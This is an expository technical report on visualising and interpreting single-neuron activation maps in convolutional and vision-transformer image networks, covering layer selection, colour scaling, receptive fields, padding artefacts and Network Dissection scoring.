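# Visualising single-neuron activations in convolutional and transformer vision models

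## What a neuron is in a vision network

A vision network is a neural network that takes an image and returns a class label, such as "pomeranian", or a list of numbers (a vector) that other software can compare with the vectors of other images or of captions. It has many layers between input and output, each made up of small units of calculation called neurons. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights learned in training, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives a toy example with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. The sum is 0.666, which the nonlinear function leaves unchanged because it is positive.

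In the layers discussed here, a neuron repeats this sum at every position of the image, producing a grid of values called its activation map. To find out what the neuron responds to, researchers enlarge the map to the size of the photograph, colour it and lay it over the photograph. The resulting heatmap is bright where the neuron's value is high. The two main architectures, convolutional networks and vision transformers, compute the grid differently, but their methods are more similar than their names suggest.

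### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer holds a set of filters. Each filter is a small block of weights that fits over a small window of the input, and the layer applies it at one window after another without changing the weights. Lin, Chen and Yan (2013), in *Network In Network*, write the calculation as

$$f_{i,j,k} = \max(w_k^{T} x_{i,j},\ 0)$$

Here $x_{i,j}$ is the window of input centred on position $(i,j)$, $w_k$ holds the weights of filter $k$, and $f_{i,j,k}$ is the output. Channel $k$ is the grid of outputs from filter $k$ at all positions. Since $w_k$ does not depend on position, high values in the top left and bottom right corners come from applying the same weights. The outer function, $\max(\cdot, 0)$, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

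*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) studies a network that takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The first layer has 96 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which makes 147 weights per filter. After pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, this layer outputs 96 grids of 55 by 55 cells. The top convolutional layer, also after pooling, outputs 256 grids of only 6 by 6. Deep maps are therefore coarse, and a heatmap from a deep layer looks smooth because it has been enlarged.

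Some researchers use "neuron" for a single cell of the grid and call the whole grid a channel. Others use it for the filter together with its entire grid, as do most of the papers that Feucht and Bau review. From here on, this report uses the second meaning, with "unit" as a synonym.

Each cell of a convolutional map depends on a bounded part of the image, its receptive field. In the first layer, this is the filter's window. Two stacked 3 by 3 filters cover 5 by 5 pixels, and pooling widens the region faster. As receptive fields grow, neurons respond to different features. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges with particular colours in layer 2, textures such as mesh in layer 3, dog faces and birds' legs in layer 4, and whole objects in varying poses in layer 5.

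### Vision transformers

The transformer was originally an architecture for text. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied it to images with as few changes as possible and named the result the Vision Transformer, or ViT. ViT cuts an image of $H$ by $W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of $P$ by $P$ pixels. A learned linear map turns the pixels of each patch into a vector of $D$ numbers, and the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position. The sum is called a token. The network also places a CLS (short for "class") token, which belongs to no patch, before the patch tokens. The classifier uses the final state of the CLS token as a summary of the image to predict the label.

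The tokens then go through a stack of blocks, each with two steps:

$$z' = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z)) + z$$

$$z'' = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')) + z'$$

MSA is multi-headed self-attention. Several "heads" work in parallel, each giving every token a weighted average of information from all tokens. The weights differ between heads, and the network computes them for each image. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, processes each token separately. LN, or layer normalisation, rescales a token's numbers before each step.

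The "$+\,z$" and "$+\,z'$" terms are residual connections, which add each step's input to its result so that the old content stays in the sum. This is one reason to treat a token deep in the network as still belonging to its patch. That assumption is reasonable but can fail, because attention adds information from other tokens in every block.

The MLP layer expands each token's vector, applies a nonlinearity and contracts the vector again. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe, the vector grows from 768 numbers to 3,072 and then shrinks back to 768. A neuron of a vision transformer is one coordinate of the expanded vector, though researchers do not all agree on this choice. ViT-Base has 3,072 neurons in each of its 12 blocks, or 36,864 in total.

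The nonlinearity is the Gaussian error linear unit, GELU, from Hendrycks (2016), in *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)*. ReLU gates its input by sign, while GELU weights it by size:

$$\mathrm{GELU}(x) = x\,\Phi(x)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. An input of 1 comes out as about 0.84 and an input of −1 as about −0.16; the function never drops much below −0.17. So a map taken after ReLU has a floor of exactly zero, whereas a map taken after GELU has shallow negative regions that a colour scale must deal with somehow.

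### The MLP layer as a 1×1 convolution

Write $u_p$ for the normalised token of patch $p$. The value of MLP neuron $k$ at that patch is

$$h_{p,k} = \mathrm{GELU}(w_k^{T} u_p + b_k)$$

The weights $w_k$ and the constant $b_k$ are the same for every patch. In a convolutional layer whose window is a single cell, $x_{i,j}$ in the earlier formula is the list of all channel values at cell $(i,j)$, and the filter computes a weighted sum of that list at each cell. Convolutional layers commonly add a constant too. If the patch number $p$ is replaced by the patch's row and column, the linear step of the transformer neuron is therefore the same as that of this 1×1 convolution.

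The equivalence is exact, and people have known about it for as long as transformers have existed. *Network In Network* had already put small MLPs inside a convolutional network and described their layers as convolutions with a 1×1 kernel. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, also describes its feed-forward layer as "two convolutions with kernel size 1". *MLP-Mixer* (2021) notes the same equivalence for an image architecture that has neither attention nor ordinary convolutions.

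An MLP neuron's $N$ patch values can therefore be arranged in the patches' image positions to form a grid, like that of a convolutional channel. The neuron also has a value at the CLS token, which has no position on this grid.

Although the grids are alike, their cells differ in how much of the image can affect them. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that in a ViT only the MLP layers are local, while self-attention is global. After one attention step any patch can influence any other, so the receptive field of a ViT neuron at a single patch is in principle the whole image. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) gives some idea of how much this matters. Karjauv applied the final classification step of several trained networks to each cell of the last grid separately, and counted how often a cell outside the labelled object was still classified as the object. In two attention-based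 networks, Swin and MaxViT, this happened for at least one background cell in 89.2% and 90.3% of images, respectively. When the object was covered up, the figures fell to 35.8% and 37.9%, so many of these background classifications had depended on information from the object itself.

Three convolutional networks started lower, between 34.5% and 55.3%. But one of them, EfficientNet, fell from 55.3% to 24.6%, which is nearly as large a drop in proportion. Convolutional receptive fields are wide by the last layer, and the amount of spillover varies. Karjauv measured class predictions, and neither Swin nor MaxViT is a plain ViT, so the results do not apply directly to single neurons. They are still a reason not to treat a bright cell as proof that the pattern lies under it.

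### Pictures that resemble an activation map

Several other images in the literature look like activation maps, or go by similar names, and answer different questions.

A gradient saliency map shows which pixels, if altered slightly, would change a class score the most. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel and plots its magnitude.

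A class activation map shows which regions contributed to the score for a chosen class. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, define it, for networks that average each final map and feed the averages to a linear classifier, as

$$M_c(x,y) = \sum_k w_k^{c}\, f_k(x,y)$$

where $f_k$ is the activation map of neuron $k$ in the last convolutional layer and $w_k^{c}$ is the weight that links this neuron to class $c$. Single-neuron maps are thus the ingredients. A weight can be negative, and then the places where the neuron is most active count against the class.

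An attention map shows the weights of one attention head in a transformer. These weights indicate which tokens a given token, often the CLS token, draws information from. The number in each cell is one token's weight in an average, not the activation of an MLP neuron.

Feature visualisation answers the question of what image would excite a neuron most. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, proposed to search for it directly:

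$$x^{*} = \arg\max_{\lVert x \rVert = \rho} h(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the neuron's value for input $x$ and $\rho$ limits the overall size of the input. The search begins with an arbitrary image and follows the gradient uphill. The outcome is a synthetic picture, tied to no photograph, and without further constraints it tends to fill up with fine, meaningless patterns, as *Feature Visualization* (2017) shows at length.

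Probably the most serious of these mistakes is to treat a neuron's map as an explanation of the network's answer. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over test images and, at each position, recorded the total activity of the strongest neuron in layer 5 and the probability of the correct class. In a picture of a car, the strongest neuron responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the class probability fell most when the square hid a wheel. In another picture, the strongest neuron responded to human faces, but the classification depended on the dog.

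### Neurons with one meaning or several

A monosemantic neuron responds to one kind of thing, while a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard example of a polysemantic neuron, which is in the image classifier InceptionV1 and responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. The researchers rejected a shared feature as the explanation because images synthesised for the neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as separate items. They suggest that the cause is superposition, in which a network spreads one feature over many neurons and so represents more features than it has neurons.

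Researchers disagree about how common polysemantic neurons are. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade, 2023) calls neurons "typically polysemantic". Olah and colleagues, who report thousands of hours of study, hold that the typical neuron is understandable. They include weighted combinations of neurons in that claim, and they acknowledge that many other researchers are deeply skeptical. The two positions are closer than they sound, because one can often understand a polysemantic neuron case by case.

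Under either view, a heatmap of a single image can hide some of what a neuron responds to. In a street scene, the cat-and-car neuron would activate on a car and look exactly like a car detector. The cats would show up only in its top-activating images, the images in a large dataset on which its value is highest. Even a neuron with a single meaning can be mislabelled. *Feature Visualization* describes one that seemed at first to respond to the tops of dogs' heads. More varied synthetic images suggested that it responded to fur texture, and the dataset images that activated it included a spoon of similar texture and colour.

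### From digits to transformers

In 2009, Erhan and colleagues studied small networks, some of them trained on handwritten digits, where early neurons responded most to strokes in particular places and late ones to whole digits. Zeiler and Fergus did similar work on large networks that classify photographs, in a paper that appeared online in 2013 and at a conference in 2014. For each neuron, they showed the nine strongest activations in a validation set and a reconstruction of the image structure behind each one. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) provided a free tool that displayed activations live as the user moved in front of a webcam. All of this work concerned convolutional networks, which still dominated computer vision when Dosovitskiy and colleagues published the ViT in 2020. Researchers have since applied methods for reading channels to token grids,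 and Karjauv now uses one term, "spatial feature grid", for the final grids of both architectures.

Several model names recur in this work. ResNet is a convolutional network with residual connections, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues used as their convolutional baseline. ViT is the plain transformer described above. CLIP, DINO and the masked autoencoder (MAE) are ways of training a network. CLIP trains an image network and a text network together so that a picture and its caption receive similar vectors. The image network can be a ResNet or a ViT. DINO uses no labels or captions. It trains one copy of a network to reproduce the output of another copy that receives a different view of the same picture. MAE trains a network to fill in hidden patches of a picture.

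## One photograph through a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16

A single colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is enough to show the whole procedure in both architectures. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the family of convolutional networks that includes the 50-layer ResNet-50. The transformer, ViT-B/16, is the Base model with patches of 16 by 16 pixels. The third of ResNet-50's four stages outputs a grid of 14 by 14 cells, and ViT-B/16 cuts the photograph into 14 by 14 patches. Each cell therefore corresponds to a square of 16 by 16 pixels in both networks, which makes this a convenient place to compare them. The activation values in the examples below are illustrative, but the grid sizes and formulas are those of the real networks.

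### Recording a layer and selecting a neuron

The third stage of ResNet-50 has six blocks. Each block applies 256 filters of 1×1, then 256 of 3×3, then 1,024 of 1×1. It then adds its input to the result and applies ReLU. Each of the stage's 1,024 output channels is therefore a running total of contributions from all six blocks, rather than the output of a single filter. A channel still has one non-negative value per cell, so it can be shown as a heatmap.

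The stage goes by several names, which causes mistakes. The layer table in *Biologically inspired deep residual networks for computer vision applications* (2022) lists it as conv4_x, because the numbering starts with the single convolution at the beginning of the network. In the PyTorch software library, it is "layer3". PyTorch's *Feature extraction for model inspection* lists the stage's last recordable point as "layer3.5.relu_2", which means the third use of ReLU in the sixth block, since blocks are numbered from 0. Someone who types "layer3.5.relu" gets the first ReLU of that block, which has 256 channels instead of 1,024, without an error message.

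The place to record activations in ViT-B/16 is the GELU output inside the MLP layer of a middle block, such as the sixth of the 12. *What Do Vision Transformers Learn* (Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2022) uses this output by default. The MLP layer's final output is easier to find in most software, but by that point the layer has contracted the vector to 768 numbers per token. For one photograph, the GELU output has 3,072 values for each of 197 tokens (196 patches and the CLS token), or 605,184 in total, compared with 200,704 for the ResNet stage.

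The rest of the procedure is short:

```
image = preprocess(photo)              # 224 x 224 pixels
A     = record(network, layer, image)  # one forward pass

# ResNet-50, third stage: A is 1024 x 14 x 14
map   = A[k]                           # neuron k

# ViT-B/16, GELU output: A is 197 x 3072
v     = A[:, k]                        # neuron k: 197 values
v     = v[extra:]                      # drop CLS and any registers
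map   = reshape(v, 14, 14)             # fill row by row

big     = upsample(map, 224, 224)
scaled  = clip((big - low) / (high - low), 0, 1)
overlay = 0.4 * image + 0.6 * colour(scaled)
```

Gosthipaty and Paul (2022), in *Investigating Vision Transformer representations*, provide working code for most of these steps. Their tutorial draws attention maps, but the steps from token grid to overlay are the same. They resize the photograph to 256 by 256 pixels, crop it to the central 224 by 224 and rescale the pixel values. The original ViT takes values between −1 and 1, while DINO takes values standardised with the mean and standard deviation of ImageNet, the large set of labelled photographs used to train many of these networks. Using the wrong rescaling changes the activations without raising an error.

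The heatmap has to go over the cropped picture, but in one part of the tutorial the code stretches it over the uncropped photograph. The crop removed 16 of 256 pixels on each side, so the edges of the map land 6.25% of the picture's width too far out. This error is one patch wide, enough to put a highlight beside a small object instead of on it.

Mistakes in the reshaping step are harder to notice. Counting from 0, patch $p$ belongs in row $\lfloor p/14 \rfloor$ and column $p \bmod 14$. Patch 100 is therefore in row 7, column 2, and covers pixel rows 112 to 127 and pixel columns 32 to 47. If the code doesn't drop the CLS value, the 197 values don't fit the $14 \times 14$ grid and the program stops. If it drops the last value instead of the first, the remaining 196 fit and the program runs, but the CLS value is in the top left corner and every other value is one cell too far to the right,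 with the end of each row wrapping to the start of the next. The number of extra tokens also varies between models. Gosthipaty and Paul's code drops two for "distilled" transformers, which learned partly by imitating another network and have an additional token for that purpose.

### One value by hand

A neuron in ViT-B/16 has 768 weights. With three, the calculation fits on one line. Take the input (1, −2, 0.5), the weights (0.4, −0.3, 1.0) and the constant −0.2:

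$$0.4 \cdot 1 + (-0.3)(-2) + 1.0 \cdot 0.5 - 0.2 = 1.3$$

ReLU leaves the pre-activation of 1.3 unchanged. GELU multiplies it by $\Phi(1.3) \approx 0.903$, which gives about 1.17. The largest contribution to the pre-activation, 0.6, comes from a negative input and a negative weight, so a high activation does not require high inputs.

Some software replaces $\Phi$ with a function that is faster to compute. One of Hendrycks's approximations is $x\,\sigma(1.702x)$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. For an input of 1.3, it gives 1.172, while the exact formula gives 1.174. The difference is too small to see in a heatmap, but it can make two implementations disagree in the third decimal place.

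Suppose the next patch has the input (−1, 1, 0.5). The sum is now −0.4. ReLU sets it to 0, whereas GELU gives −0.14. The lowest value GELU can take follows from its derivative, which *Complexity Measures for Neural Networks with General Activation Functions Using Path-based Norms* (2020) states as

$$\mathrm{GELU}'(x) = \Phi(x) + x\,\varphi(x)$$

where $\varphi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution. The derivative is zero at $x \approx -0.75$, where GELU equals about −0.17. Below that point the function rises again towards zero, so that an input of −3 gives −0.004. An output of −0.10 can come from an input of −0.25 or one of −1.5.

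When outputs are positive, a larger one always means a larger weighted sum, but this doesn't hold for negative outputs. A cell whose sum is strongly negative looks almost the same as one whose sum is zero, so shades below zero show little about how poorly a patch fits the neuron. For most purposes, the colour scale should therefore start at zero and give every negative value the lowest colour. If the negative values are of interest, a two-sided scale with a neutral colour fixed at zero is safer than one that runs from the lowest value to the highest.

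### Choosing the limits of the colour scale

The pseudocode doesn't specify `low` and `high`, which affect the picture more than any other display setting. Many plotting programs set them to the lowest and highest values in the map being plotted. Gosthipaty and Paul's attention heatmaps use this default, so each of their 12 panels has its own scale.

In this example, a GELU neuron's highest value over a large dataset is 8.0. Its activation peaks at 6.0 in photograph A and at only 0.06 in photograph B. The table shows the positions of four cells from each map on a colour scale from 0 (darkest) to 1 (brightest), assuming that the lowest value in each map is −0.17.

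| Photograph | Cell value | Own lowest to own highest | Zero to own highest | Zero to 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| A | 3.00 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| A | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.008 |
| B | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With the plotting default, photograph B produces the brighter picture, although the neuron barely activates on it. A cell with a value of exactly zero appears at 74% of full brightness. Starting the scale at zero removes that error, but the pictures for the two photographs then look identical, although the activations differ by a factor of 100. Only the scale taken from the dataset separates them, and it puts the peak in photograph B at about 2 of the 255 steps on an ordinary colour scale, which the eye cannot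 distinguish from black.

Scaling per image still shows where in a photograph a neuron is most active relative to the rest of the image. It cannot show whether the neuron is meaningfully active, so a figure that uses it should print the peak value beside each map. Dataset scaling needs a pass over many images, and a single extreme value can set the top of the scale and darken everything else. Setting the top at a high percentile, such as the value that only one cell in 1,000 exceeds, makes the scale less sensitive to extreme values. The program then clips higher values, so the brightest colour means "at least this much" and no longer ranks the strongest cells. Clipping also helps keep outlier tokens, the few patches with very large values in some transformers, from dominating the scale.

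The overlay step also adds distortion. Gosthipaty and Paul use the inferno palette, which starts at black, with an opacity of 0.6, so each pixel in the overlay is 60% palette and 40% photograph. Where the activation is zero, white sky with a brightness of 255 drops to 102, while a black coat stays at 0. The two areas look different despite having the same activation, and a reader could mistake the sky for a weak response. Printing the coloured grid alone next to the overlay, with a colour bar, avoids the confusion.

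### From 196 numbers to 50,176 pixels

A 14 by 14 map has 196 values and the photograph has 50,176 pixels, so each value has to fill 256 pixels. Nearest-neighbour enlargement copies a cell's value to its whole square. The resulting mosaic looks crude but shows exactly how much detail the network has computed. Bilinear enlargement places each value at the centre of its cell and gives every pixel a weighted average of the four nearest values. If a cell's value is 2.0 and its right-hand neighbour's is 0, the mosaic drops abruptly at the border between them, while the bilinear version slopes down over 16 pixels and passes 1.0 at the border.

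That slope comes from interpolation, which adds no new measurements. When the soft edge of a highlight follows the outline of a dog's ear, the match is partly luck, because the network produced only one number for the whole square. Viewers tend to read smooth blobs as more detailed evidence than blocks, and published figures use blobs more often.

Thresholding turns the map into a region made up of the pixels above some value. Analyses that compare a neuron with labelled objects often need such a region, and its size depends on how the map is enlarged. If a single active cell is surrounded by zeros, any threshold below the peak selects the same 256 pixels in the mosaic. Bilinear enlargement turns the cell into a peak that slopes to zero over a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A threshold at half the peak selects a rounded diamond of about 157 pixels, and a threshold at a tenth of the peak selects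 about 686. The network's output is the same in all these cases. Mikriukov and colleagues keep the enlarged map as a mask with graded values, so they do not have to choose a cut-off at this stage, but interpolation still affects the mask.

### How much of the photograph affects one cell

The activation appears on the map as a bright cell, but it can depend on a much larger area of the photograph than the square under that cell. For ResNet-50, the window sizes determine the theoretical receptive field, which is the full region that can influence a cell. In PyTorch's version, one cell depends on a square 7 pixels wide after the first convolution, 11 after the pooling step, 35 after the first stage, 91 after the second and 267 after the third. A cell near the middle of the third-stage grid can therefore depend on every pixel of a 224-pixel photograph, so by this measure the convolutional network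 is no more local than the transformer.

Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, explain why the measure is misleading. A pixel influences a cell through every path that connects them across the layers, and central pixels have far more paths than outer ones. With two stacked 3 by 3 filters, the centre pixel of the 5 by 5 field has nine paths to the output, while each corner pixel has one. Adding layers increases the difference.

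They define influence as the partial derivative $\partial y_{0,0}/\partial x_{i,j}$, the rate at which the central output changes when pixel $(i,j)$ changes slightly. The effective receptive field is the region in which this influence is not negligible. For a stack of $n$ layers with windows $k$ cells wide and all weights equal, the influence approaches a bell curve whose standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{\frac{n(k^2-1)}{12}}$$

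With 20 layers of 3 by 3 filters, the effective field has a standard deviation of about 3.7 cells, while the theoretical field is 41 cells wide. The theoretical width grows in proportion to the number of layers, $n$, but the effective width grows only with $\sqrt{n}$, so the effective field fills a smaller share of the theoretical one in deeper networks. The derivation assumes a simplified network without nonlinearities. In simulations, Luo and colleagues found that the effective size grew as $n^{0.56}$, close to the predicted $n^{0.5}$.

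Their most relevant measurement is of a ResNet trained to label street scenes, whose last grid also has one cell for every 16 pixels. The theoretical field was 505 by 505 pixels. The effective field was about 100 pixels in diameter before training and almost 150 afterwards. A circle 150 pixels across covers only 7% of the theoretical square, but it is more than nine cells wide. If the third stage of ResNet-50 behaves similarly, a bright cell reflects a neighbourhood that covers up to a third of the photograph, with most of the weight near its centre. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The effective field is also an average over many inputs, so in a particular photograph, a distinctive object near the edge of the field may matter more than a blank wall at its centre.

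No comparable bell curve constrains a ViT. Attention weights depend on the content of the patches, so a patch in the opposite corner can contribute more than the adjacent one. Gosthipaty and Paul measure how far information travels in a single attention step with the mean attention distance:

$$\bar{d} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i} \sum_{j} a_{ij}\, d_{ij}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, and $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them in pixels. A head that gave equal weight to all 196 patches would score roughly 117 pixels. On a single test photograph, they found that some heads are more local and others more global, and that heads in deeper blocks tend to be more global. Averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs, attention was more global after pretraining on a larger dataset and less global in transformers distilled from a convolutional network. Their code leaves out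 the weight on the CLS token without rescaling the others, so the distances are somewhat too short for heads that give that token a lot of weight.

Many MLP neurons in a ViT have maps that still correspond to the image, despite long attention distances. Ghiasi and colleagues show a neuron in the fifth layer that is active on nearly all patches of a gravel road and inactive on the lizard standing there. They report similar maps in deeper layers and find them surprising, because nothing in the architecture forces a token to keep describing its own patch. The exception is the last layer, where activation spreads almost evenly over the image, so there is good reason to draw maps from a middle block. These examples do not establish that every neuron is local, and a neuron's map cannot establish whether that neuron is. Luo and colleagues' derivative, which can also be computed for a single ViT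 neuron at a single patch, tests this more directly.

### Bright and dark borders

A 3 by 3 filter centred on a border cell extends one cell beyond the grid. Most convolutional networks fill the missing positions with zeros, a practice called zero padding. The zeros form an artificial edge around every image, and filters can respond to it. In a 14 by 14 grid, 52 of the 196 cells lie on the border, so an artefact one cell wide affects more than a quarter of the map.

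Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023), in *Padding Aware Neurons*, searched for filters that specialise in this edge. They compared each filter's values along one side of the grid with its values in the interior, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. This statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions and ranges from 0 to 1. An ordinary edge detector would also score highly, because the zeros form an edge. They therefore repeated the comparison using only the highest or lowest interior values, as many as there are cells along the side, and required a score of at least 0.5 in both tests.

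In ResNet-50, 81 filters passed the test, or 2.0% of those with windows of 3 by 3 or larger. Twenty of them are in the third stage, including 16 in a single layer. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 raises the count to 193. The test is also less reliable on small grids because each side has few values. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues did not examine 1 by 1 filters, so their figures do not give the share of border-sensitive neurons among the 1,024 output channels.

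In their heatmaps, one neuron is bright along the left and right sides of different photographs. These strips disappeared after they replaced zero padding with reflect padding, which fills the missing positions with a mirror image of the nearby values. Another neuron is active along the second row from the top, where its 3 by 3 window does not touch the padding. Its strip also disappeared, which suggests that an earlier layer had detected the border and passed the information on. Padding artefacts can therefore appear away from the border, where a viewer is less likely to suspect them. Rerunning the photograph with reflect padding is an easy way to check any neuron whose highlight runs parallel to an edge of the image.

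The standard image size, 224 by 224 pixels, makes matters worse because it leaves the padding uneven. A filter that moves two cells at a time, with one cell of padding, starts at position −1 on a grid 224 cells wide. Its last window covers positions 221 to 223, so it never reaches the padding on the right. Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found in *Mind the Pad* that this happens at every size-reducing layer of a ResNet. These layers in effect have padding only at the top and left, which makes the learned filters lopsided. The padding is even with images of 225 by 225 pixels, and a ResNet-50 retrained at that size classified 76.01% of test images correctly, compared with 75.65% at the standard size. The gain is small, and the change complicates comparisons like the one made here, because the third-stage grid becomes 15 by 15 and its cells no longer match the patches of ViT-B/16.

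Alsallakh and colleagues also expose these artefacts without changing the padding. They give the network an image made entirely of zeros, so any pattern in a map must come from the network itself. In a traffic-light detector, the first layer's average map was flat. The second layer's had deviations one cell wide along the borders, and in later layers these thickened into lines that moved inwards. The lines impaired detection. A clearly visible traffic light scored only 7% when it lay in the affected band, but scored high when the image was shifted up or down.

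ViT-B/16 divides each 224-pixel side of the image into exactly 14 patches without padding, so its neurons cannot respond to padded borders. But they can respond to the learned position vector in each token. A uniform grey image is a useful control for position effects in both networks.

### The same grid in Swin and ConvNeXt

Many current vision networks combine features of both architectures. Swin is a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image and shifts the windows between blocks. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network with features taken from transformers, including GELU and an MLP-like expansion in each block. Both start with cells of 4 by 4 pixels and double the cell width between stages, so for a 224-pixel image their third stages also have 14 by 14 cells.

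In the smallest standard version of each, called Tiny, a third-stage block expands 384 channels to 1,536, applies GELU and contracts again. The neurons at that point are the counterparts of the 3,072 in a ViT-B/16 block. What differs is the order in which the software stores the numbers:

| Network | Layer recorded | Usual shape | How to get neuron $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | End of third stage | 1,024 × 14 × 14 | First index $k$ |
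| ViT-B/16 | GELU, middle block | 197 × 3,072 | Column $k$, drop CLS, reshape |
| Swin-Tiny | GELU, third stage | 14 × 14 × 1,536 | Last index $k$ |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | GELU, third stage | 14 × 14 × 1,536 | Last index $k$ |

Some Swin implementations flatten the grid to 196 rows. These need reshaping as in a ViT, but all the rows are kept because Swin has no CLS token. Inside the attention step, Swin temporarily sorts the cells by window, so values recorded there are not in row-by-row image order and a plain reshape would scramble them. In ConvNeXt, the channels come first at a block's input and output, as in ResNet-50, but last where GELU acts. Printing the shape of the recorded output before selecting a neuron prevents most of these errors.

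Two grids of the same shape can hold different information in their cells. In Karjauv's cell-by-cell test, 75.2% of the cells on the labelled object received the correct class in Swin, compared with 58.3% in ConvNeXt and 33.7% in ResNet-50. Swin appears to spread information about an object over more cells, so a larger highlight in Swin may not mean that a neuron responds to a broader concept, although single neurons in the third stage may behave differently from this test.

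### Reducing a map to one number

To find a neuron's top-activating images, a researcher has to reduce each activation map to one number, then rank thousands of them. The usual choices are the mean over cells, the maximum and, in a ViT, the value at the CLS token. These can produce quite different rankings.

Suppose a neuron responds to a small bird in one photograph with a value of 8.0 in two cells and 0 in the other 194. In another photograph, a lawn gives 0.5 in every cell. The bird photograph has a mean of 0.08 and a maximum of 8.0, while the lawn photograph has 0.5 for both, so the lawn ranks first by mean and the bird ranks first by maximum. GELU sharpens this contrast because it allows negative values. If the 194 cells outside the bird have the value −0.1 instead of 0, they add up to −19.4 against +16 from the bird, and the mean falls below zero even though the neuron responds strongly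 to the bird. Setting negative values to zero before averaging prevents this.

When Ghiasi and colleagues synthesise images for a neuron, they use the sum over patches, which ranks images of equal size exactly as the mean does. The sum favours patterns that fill the frame, such as textures and backgrounds. Karjauv tested ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. The model named the correct class for 7.2% of images after averaging over the grid, but the correct class came first in at least one cell for 38.9%. The second figure is inflated because a grid offers many chances to be right once, but the gap is consistent with Karjauv's explanation that weak responses elsewhere dilute the strong response to a small object.

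Ranking images by their maximum activation picks up small objects, but the score depends on a single cell, so a padding artefact in one corner or an outlier token can put an image at the top of the list regardless of its content. Averaging the five or ten highest cells is a reasonable compromise, though the number is arbitrary and favours objects that cover about that many cells.

In a middle block, a neuron's value at the CLS token is a poor summary of its activation map, even though the classifier reads its answer from that token. Ghiasi and colleagues kept the CLS token out of the first 11 blocks of a ViT-B/16 and inserted it before the last block with the same fixed value for every image. The network still classified 78.61% of ImageNet's validation images correctly, against 84.20% normally, so the token can pick up most of the information the classifier uses in the final block alone.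 A neuron can also be active at the CLS token and at no patch, in which case a ranking by CLS value and the heatmaps describe different behaviour. ResNet-50, Swin and ConvNeXt have no CLS token, so a ranking that has to work across architectures must use the mean, the maximum or a compromise between them.

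## Network Dissection: scoring convolutional maps against labelled regions

A heatmap shows where a neuron is active, but the viewer still has to decide whether the bright region means "car", "road" or nothing in particular. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced that judgement with a score. It treats each neuron as if it were outlining one kind of thing, and measures how well those outlines match existing labels. The method needs only forward passes, so it works on any trained convolutional network without altering it.

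The labels come from Broden (short for "broadly and densely labeled"), a dataset that Bau and colleagues assembled from five existing collections. It has 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to headboards, flowers and streets. It contains 63,305 images, according to slides for the conference talk by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017). Most labels mark individual pixels, but texture and scene labels cover whole images. One pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

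### From map to score

The procedure for neuron $k$ has five steps:

1. Run every image $x$ through the network and keep the neuron's activation map, $A_k(x)$.
2. Find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of the neuron's values exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the label mask by bilinear interpolation.
4. Mark every pixel at or above $T_k$. The marked pixels form a binary mask, $M_k(x)$.
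5. Compare this mask with the label mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$.

The comparison uses intersection over union (IoU), summed over the dataset:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

Suppose that in one photograph a neuron exceeds its threshold at 400 pixels, the label "car" covers 900 pixels, and 260 pixels are in both regions. The union is 400 + 900 − 260 = 1,040 pixels, so the IoU is 260/1,040 = 0.25. The final score divides the total intersection by the total union across all photographs, so a few well-chosen images can't produce a high score. If a second photograph has a 900-pixel car and the neuron stays below its threshold throughout, the score falls to 260/1,940, or 0.13. If a third has no car but the neuron exceeds its threshold at 200 pixels on a lawn, the score falls to 260/2,140, or 0.12.

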